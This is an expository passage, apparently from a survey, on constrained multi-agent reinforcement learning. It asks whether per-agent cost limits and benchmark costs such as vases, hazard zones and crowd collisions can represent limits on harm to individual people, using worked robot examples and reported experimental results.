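In both the speed-rule tasks and the StarCraft battles, every agent incurs the same team cost. When Ant goes too fast, all four agents moving its legs incur a cost of 1, whichever leg was responsible. When a soldier dies, all eight agents incur the cost. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that limits on individual agents' costs remain untested and would require one multiplier per agent, whereas CA-MAMBA has one for the team.

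The agents in the earlier tasks also share the same cost. The formal model of Gu and colleagues gives each agent its own costs, but their MuJoCo cost formulas use the position of the robot's torso, their Robosuite formulas use the gripper or the peg, and neither set distinguishes between agents. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks for a pair of robot hands also support several agents, but their cost covers the joints of a forefinger and has no separate version for each agent. MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps a separate multiplier for each agent, but on these tasks all the multipliers respond to the same cost, so four agents with identical limits effectively have one constraint.

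When costs do differ between agents, a team average can hide which agents incur them. CA-MAMBA's formal definition uses the mean of the agents' costs. With four agents and a limit of 25 on the mean, one agent could incur a cost of 100 without exceeding the limit if the others incur none. The StarCraft figures are ambiguous in the same way. An average loss of 2.05 soldiers out of eight could mean that each soldier dies in about a quarter of the battles, or that the same two die in nearly all of them.

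In both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent's update uses only that agent's own costs. Giving agents different costs would also test this feature, which a shared cost never does. Suppose a forklift and a cart share a reward, and the cart has a cost limit of 25. If the forklift takes its short route, the team earns 10, but the cart has to swerve and incurs a cost of 40. If the forklift takes a detour, the team earns 9 and the cart incurs a cost of 5. The cart can also wait, which incurs no cost but cuts the team's reward to 4 when the forklift takes the short route.

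The forklift has no cost of its own, so it keeps to the short route as long as that earns more. The cart's multiplier can change only the cart's behaviour, so the cart has to wait in 37.5 per cent of episodes to bring its average cost down to 25. The team then earns 7.75 on average, less than the 9 it would earn if the forklift always took the detour. With a shared cost, the swerving would also count towards the forklift's cost, which would give it a reason to take the detour. The exact version of MACPO limits how much the forklift's updates can raise the cart's cost, but it does not make the forklift help a cart that is already over its limit.

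### Environments with a cost for each agent

Much of the other work on teams also has a single cost. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a single robot with separate limits on hazards and pillars, and the robot meets both, but its team experiment, which penalises collisions between agents, uses one cost for everyone. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) likewise defines one cost for which all the agents are jointly responsible, with one limit per episode.

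A limit shared by all agents is sometimes appropriate. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) considers buildings that draw power from the same grid and vehicles that share charging stations. The grid's total supply is limited, whichever building uses it. However, the method assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, which rules out robots that could collide.

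Other papers define a separate limit for each agent. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) gives every agent its own list of costs and builds on the turn-by-turn update of Gu and colleagues. As with single-agent papers, this definition alone doesn't show that the costs differ in the experiments. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) includes HalfCheetah tasks in which the robot must not hit a wall moving ahead of it. In the two-agent version, the agents share one body, so any crash involves both.

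*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives each agent its own cost and its own limit. But it measures safety by the sum of the agents' costs, so an attack that only moved cost from one agent to another would not change the result.

The clearest case of different costs is in Safety-Gymnasium's multi-goal tasks, where several robots move around the same room. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses these tasks with one hazard limit for each agent. Each update of its method, CoMOGA, looks for the shortest step that raises every reward by a required amount and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. If the current policy breaks any limit, the update ignores the rewards and takes a recovery step much like SDAC's gradient integration.

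CoMOGA puts all the costs into one problem for one policy, so in the forklift example it could change the forklift's route to lower the cart's cost. The drawback is that a single policy chooses the actions for the whole team, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate policy for each agent.

Kim and colleagues report that CoMOGA satisfied the constraints on all their tasks. Among these team studies, this is the best evidence that agents with different costs can each stay within their own limits. The overall result does not show how close each agent came to its limit or whether every training run met all the limits. Checking this would require each agent's cost from each run.

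## Whether a cost limit can stand for a limit on harm to one person

In a team, a cost limit usually applies to the agent that acts. A different proposal gives each person whom the system can affect a cost that measures harm to them and a limit on that cost. The result is a CMDP with one constraint per person, J_p(π) ≤ d_p, where J_p is the expected harm to person p per episode. No amount of reward, and no reduction in harm to anyone else, can justify exceeding d_p. The benchmark results show how well current algorithms could protect people in this way only if the benchmarks' costs, which involve vases, danger zones and speed rules, are enough like harm to a person.

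### Three people and one robot

Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies across a ward where Ana, Ben and Chloe each work at a desk. Every route passes one desk, and the robot spends 24 steps too close to the person there. A trip earns a reward of 10 if it passes Chloe, 9 if it passes Ben and 8 if it passes Ana. The robot can also stay still, which earns nothing and harms nobody. The designer would accept an average of 10 steps per episode too close to each person.

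The table gives the best policy under three rules.

| Rule | Trips past Ana, Ben, Chloe | Cost to Ana, Ben, Chloe | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at most 30 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0, 0, 24 | 10 |
| At most 10 for each person | 17%, 42%, 42% | 4, 10, 10 | 9.25 |
| Total of at most 10 | 0%, 0%, 42% | 0, 0, 10 | 4.17 |

With a limit of 30 on the total, the robot passes Chloe every time, and her cost is more than twice what the designer would accept. With separate limits, the robot varies which desk it passes. This spreads the harm without reducing the total, which is still 24, and the reward falls by 0.75. Lowering the total limit to 10 would protect everyone, but the robot would stay put in 58 per cent of episodes and lose more than half its reward, and Chloe would still bear all the remaining harm.

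A cost limit gives a policy no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit. If a detour could reduce Chloe's cost from 10 to 0 for a loss of 0.01 in reward, the best policy would not take it. The saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe is plausible for time spent on a floor marking, but Chloe would probably prefer the detour.

### What a faithful stand-in needs

A benchmark would have to meet six conditions to represent limits on harm to individual people. The table shows which of these conditions each of four common sources of cost meets.

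| Condition | Vases | Hazard zones | Speed rules | Gremlins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cost for each individual | No, one for all vases | No | No | No, one for all gremlins |
| A cost tied to whoever is harmed | Only as a kind | No, a zone is a place | No, it describes the robot | Only as a kind |
| The same individuals in every episode | No | No | No individuals | No |
| Individuals who move and react | Move only when pushed | No | No individuals | Move, but on fixed paths |
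| Harms of different severity | Partly, contact and movement can have separate costs | No | No | No |
| Limits that conflict because interests do | No | No | Only through the designer's thresholds | No |

Programmers could easily add a cost for each vase or gremlin, but costs are also pooled outside the software. Even Ray and colleagues' example of a transferable prohibition, a cost for striking a human, covers all humans at once.

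**Who acts and who is harmed.** The constrained Markov game that Ji and colleagues use for teams indexes costs by who acts. A bystander has no policy and therefore no index in the model. Let H_ip be the expected harm that robot i does to person p. Limits on agents and limits on people then restrict different sums:

- a limit on robot i restricts Σ_p H_ip, the harm it does to everyone
- a limit for person p restricts Σ_i H_ip, the harm that all the robots do to that person

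If two robots each have a cost limit of 10 and each incurs all 10 near Chloe, both meet their limits while Chloe's cost is 20. Neither robot could detect this from its own cost. The designer could keep Chloe's total within 10 steps by allowing each robot 5, but some of those steps would go unused whenever one robot didn't need to pass her desk. Calculating each person's cost from the actions of all the robots would avoid this, though the robots would have to be trained together on that cost.

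Safety Gym creates a new layout before every episode, so no vase exists for longer than one episode. For someone who works at the same desk all year, an average of 10 steps per episode means a total of 2,500 steps over 250 episodes. If a different visitor sits at the desk each day, the same limit applies to the average across visitors and doesn't protect any one of them. Each visitor has a 42 per cent chance of 24 steps and a 58 per cent chance of none, and those who get 24 don't benefit when others get none.

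People's reactions to a robot can change what a cost measures. Suppose Chloe starts leaving her desk whenever the robot approaches. Her measured cost drops to zero, her limit no longer binds, and further training sends the robot past her desk every time. The robot now disrupts her work more than before, even though her measured cost is zero. Tests with gremlins can't reveal this problem because gremlins follow the same paths whatever the robot does.

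If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a light touch counts the same as a broken arm. Research on robots that move among pedestrians grades harm more finely, but usually in the reward. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives the robot 1 for reaching the goal and deducts 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also deducts up to 0.025 for each step the robot spends within 20 centimetres of someone, so 20 steps at the maximum penalty count as much as hitting a person. Only the nearest person affects the score.

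*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) penalizes the robot for entering someone's personal space, and the penalty rises with the robot's speed, up to double at full speed. It also distinguishes collisions the robot could have avoided by yielding from those it could not. A cost limit would need a similar distinction, because otherwise a person walking into a stationary robot would count towards the limit. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work by Flögel and colleagues that gives each person their own threshold distance. These penalties and distances could all serve as costs in a CMDP. When they are part of a reward instead, progress towards the goal can outweigh harm to one person.

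Limits that protect different people may be impossible to meet together, unlike a high-speed and a low-speed limit, which a range of speeds can satisfy. Suppose the designer lowers the limit on the ward to 7 steps for each person. The robot can then make a trip in at most 87.5 per cent of episodes. If a patient needs supplies in at least 95 per cent of episodes, no policy meets all four limits, and somebody has to decide whose limit to relax.

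### Rare but severe harm

A limit on expected cost allows an injury of any severity if it is rare enough. If an injury has cost s and a person's limit is d, the injury can happen in up to a fraction d/s of episodes. The table compares four kinds of limit on one person's cost for an injury that counts as 900 steps of being too close, assuming the person's cost is zero in all other episodes.

| Kind of limit | Requirement | Highest frequency of injury it allows |
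|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost of at most 10 | 1 episode in 90 |
| Probability | Cost above 25 in at most 2% of episodes | 1 in 50 |
| Tail average | Mean of at most 25 over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 in 720 |
| Worst case | Cost never above 25 | Never |

With 250 episodes a year, the limit on the average would allow nearly three injuries a year. The limit on probability is the loosest, and it would allow injuries just as often if each counted as 90,000. Under the limit on the tail average, an injury twice as severe must be half as frequent.

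Tail limits are harder to check. The worst 5 per cent of 20 test episodes is a single episode, and a test of 100 episodes would miss an injury that occurs in 1 of every 720 episodes about 87 per cent of the time. A worst-case limit may be impossible for any policy to guarantee, because people can step in front of a robot or walk into one that has stopped. The designer therefore has to assume a maximum speed at which people move, and the guarantee holds only if nobody moves faster.

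The phrase "zero constraint violation" can also mislead. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training meets its limits, which is stronger than a guarantee about the final policy alone. However, the limits apply to expected cost, even in the version with separate limits for individual steps. If a collision costs 1, a limit of 0.01 at one step allows a collision at that step in one episode out of a hundred. The basic guarantee also requires a policy already known to meet every limit by a margin, such as a very cautious hand-written controller for a car. If no such policy is known, another version of the algorithm breaks the limits by a bounded total amount while searching for one.

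### Robots among pedestrians

The experiments closest to the proposal involve simulated crowds. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of gradient shaping, trained a robot to cross a 12-metre square containing 20 simulated people. The program draws a safety circle around each person and around each position it predicts for them. At each step, the cost is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any circle. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier holds the expected total cost near a set value.

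The circles around predicted positions grow when the predictions are poor. The program compares each past prediction with where the person actually went and updates an error bound b:

b ← b + γ(m − α)

Here m is 1 if the error was larger than b and 0 otherwise, α is the share of errors that may exceed the bound, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error larger than b widens the bound by 0.045 and any other error narrows it by 0.005, so the bound settles where about one error in ten exceeds it. The method therefore gives more room to people who move unpredictably, an adjustment that vases and hazard zones don't require.

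All 20 people share one cost, which depends only on the robot's deepest intrusion into any person's circle. If the robot is 30 centimetres inside one person's circle and 20 centimetres inside the circles of four others, the cost is the same as if those four were absent.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, come closer to separate limits. Their robot follows one person through a crowd of 39 others, in rooms up to 20 metres across. It has three costs, each with its own multiplier:

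- the following cost grows with the distance to the target person beyond 1 metre
- the human cost grows with the deepest intrusion on the other pedestrians
- the obstacle cost grows as the robot gets closer than 50 centimetres to an obstacle

The human and obstacle costs have upper limits. The following cost has a target value, because the robot should neither lose the person nor crowd them. Its multiplier can become negative, and training then rewards the robot for keeping more distance.

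Gong and colleagues then changed the limits to favour either the bystanders or the person being followed. They compared this with putting all three costs into the reward and doubling one of the weights. The results come from 1,250 test episodes across five random seeds.

| Setting | Episodes with a human collision | Episodes in which the robot lost the target | Average distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
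| Following 4.0, human 3.2 | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
| Following 3.6, human 3.6 | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Following 3.2, human 4.0 | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
| Equal reward weights | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
| Human weight doubled | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Following weight doubled | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

Changing the limits had the intended effect each time. Between the first and third settings, the share of episodes in which the robot lost its target fell by 6.9 percentage points, while the share in which it collided with a person rose by 5.4 points. The limits made explicit how much risk bystanders bore for the benefit of the person being followed. Doubling the reward weight for human safety changed almost nothing, and doubling the weight for following made both outcomes worse. This is good evidence that limits are easier to use than reward weights, although it covers only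 one doubling of each weight.

The robot benchmark is weaker evidence about limits for individual people. Only the target has a separate cost, which measures how well the robot keeps up with the target rather than how much the robot harms them. The 39 bystanders share one limit. The published tables give rates of collisions and lost targets instead of comparing the three average costs with their limits, so they don't show how often one policy met all three limits.

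Pooling also hides each bystander's risk. If the risk is spread evenly, a collision rate of 10.72 per cent gives each bystander about a 1 in 360 chance of being hit per episode. Someone in the crowd for 250 episodes would then have about a 50 per cent chance of being hit at least once. But the risk may be uneven, since the simulated people differ in size and top speed (0.7 to 1.4 metres per second). Slower people might be hit more often, and a limit on the pooled cost would not prevent this.

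### Limits for social groups

Research on fairness sets limits for groups of people instead of individuals. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, limit the difference between two groups' returns on every task:

|J_i(r_m) − J_j(r_m)| ≤ ε for each pair of groups i, j and each task m

Each absolute value becomes two ordinary limits, one on how far one group's return may rise above the other's and one on how far it may fall below. With two groups and two tasks, each policy update has four limits. Song and colleagues extended FOCOPS to handle them together, with a multiplier for each.

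The "social groups" in the main experiments are simulated robots with different bodies. One experiment compares Ant with Humanoid, and another compares an ordinary HalfCheetah with one that has feet twice as large. The tasks are running forwards and backwards. In all six experiments, the new method had a smaller maximum fairness violation than an earlier method that alternated between the two tasks. For the HalfCheetahs, the new method's violation was 166 and the earlier method's was 392. For Ant and Humanoid, the figures were 336 and 406. The paper also calls this figure a fairness gap. If it is the excess over the tolerance ε, neither method met the limits in any of the six experiments.

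These experiments have only two groups at a time. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), an earlier paper on equalising returns, also leaves settings with more than two demographic groups to future work. The groups in these experiments do not interact. Each has its own policy and its own physics, so no action helps one group and harms the other. A limit on the gap between groups also differs from a limit on harm, because the robot on the ward could satisfy it by harming Ana, Ben and Chloe equally badly.

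*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) instead guarantees every group a minimum reward. This is closer to the proposal, because one group's gain can't make up for another's shortfall. The theory also covers overlapping groups. With d yes-or-no attributes there can be 2^d combinations, so 20 attributes can give more than a million limits, and updating a separate multiplier for each would be impractical. The algorithm instead treats training as a game between a "regulator" and a learner. The regulator puts all the weight on the group furthest below its minimum, and the learner then finds the best policy for the average of the weights so far.

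Eaton and colleagues' method resembles the most-violated rule, which did badly in the gradient shaping experiments with three limits. Unlike that rule, it averages over rounds, so a group that received weight earlier keeps some of it. The method could in principle handle a separate limit for each person in a large crowd.

The experiment tests a much smaller case than the theory covers. An agent moves around a graph whose nodes are divided into three groups by number of connections, and each visit gives the node's group a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without minimums, the best policy is to go to a node worth 0.3 and stay there. With a minimum average of 0.04 per step for each group, the algorithm met all three minimums within a few iterations. Even with no time spent travelling between nodes, these minimums require the agent to spend at least 40 per cent of its time in the group worth 0.1 and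 20 per cent in the group worth 0.2, which lowers the highest possible average reward from 0.3 to 0.2.

The solution is a mixture of policies, and the minimums hold only on average over the mixture. Eaton and colleagues note that a single policy in it may badly violate them, just as an average over training runs can hide violations in a single run. On the ward, a mixture could contain one policy that always passes Ana, another that always passes Ben and a third that always passes Chloe. If the hospital drew one at random and used it all year, one person would bear all the harm, even though the mixture met every limit. Eaton and colleagues propose replacing each condition g ≤ 0 with max(0, g) ≤ 0, so that room to spare under one policy can't offset a violation under another.

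### Weighing effects on others

Instead of setting limits, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents in a small grid world each need the same key to finish a task. An agent that ignores the other leaves with the key and gets a return of −24, while the other gets −123. Returning the key takes one extra step and changes the returns to −25 and −33. The first agent loses 1 and the other gains 90, so returning the key is worthwhile if the coefficient is above 1/90. Above a coefficient of 1, the agent lets the other use the key first, which gives it a return of −33 and the other −25.

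A weight works well here because returning the key takes few steps. If it took 50 steps, an agent with a coefficient of 0.5 would keep the key, because half of the other agent's loss of 90 is less than 50. A limit on the other agent's loss would still require returning the key.

Giving one person more weight can shift harm to another, as an example with three agents shows. All three want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 for the owner, the acting agent takes a longer path around the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, losing 50 itself and forcing the third agent to take the longer path too. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells the example, calling the owner Alice and the third agent Bob. A limit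 on Bob's extra steps could rule out the fence, which a weight would only make less attractive.

The 2021 paper also proposes a rule that replaces the weighted sum with the expected return of whoever would be worst off. This rule still averages each person's return over episodes, so it protects the worst-off person on average but not in their worst episode. A related rule maximises the lowest return across the value functions the agent thinks possible. This guards against being wrong about what others want, which is a separate problem from rare accidents.

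Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. Separate limits partly avoid this problem, because each person's harm is compared only with that person's own limit. The designer must still compare harm between people when choosing the limits or when one of them has to be relaxed.

### Whether failures and successes carry over

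The best argument for using the existing benchmarks is that the mathematics of k limits is the same whatever the costs describe. If the third cost measures contact with Chloe instead of contact with vases, the gradients, multipliers and trust regions work the same way. A multiplier that adjusts late will still overshoot, and two opposed gradients can still leave no allowed step. These failures occur even when the simulator reports every cost exactly and nothing in the room reacts to the robot, so replacing the vases with people would not remove any of their causes.

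In Lim and Yoo's test with six cost limits, SDAC's update broke down because the gradients differed greatly in size. Costs that measure harm to people would probably have the same problem if some measured discomfort and others serious injury.

Some failures are not warnings, however, because the tasks contain near-duplicate limits that a designer would never set for people. People can also make a task easier by stepping aside, but the two crowd experiments show that this effect is hard to predict. Both groups tested their robots after replacing the rule that controls the pedestrians with the social force model, in which people adjust their speed and direction as if nearby people pushed or pulled them. After the change, the best version's collision rate fell from 2.93 to 1.04 per cent in the 2025 experiment, but the rate of collisions with people rose from 10.72 to 20.08 per cent in the 2026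 experiment.

Keeping within three cost limits in a simulator shows that the optimisation can work, but a policy used on a real ward also needs accurate measurements of harm. Gong and colleagues ran their policy on a real robot, which completed 7 of 10 runs. They attribute the three failures to missed moving obstacles, errors in locating fixed boundaries and a target who walked faster than the robot could drive. If a robot fails to detect a person, it records no harm to them, so the measured cost can be very low even when that person is in great danger.

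Even in simulation, good results depended on how the pedestrians behaved. The table shows the rate of collisions with people when the pedestrians behaved differently from those in training. The figures for the 2025 experiment are averages over three training seeds.

| Crowd | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.93% | 10.72% |
| Some people moving faster | 12.75% | 19.36% |
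| People walking in groups | 5.71% | 32.64% |

The constrained methods still had the highest success rate in each of these crowds, but their level of safety did not hold. In the 2025 experiment, faster pedestrians also raised the share of time in which the robot intruded on people's future paths from 2.72 to 6.82 per cent. That measure is close to the cost that training controls. A limit on harm to a person concerns the level of harm, so a policy that only just met such a limit in training could exceed it severalfold in a faster crowd, even if it remained the best policy available.
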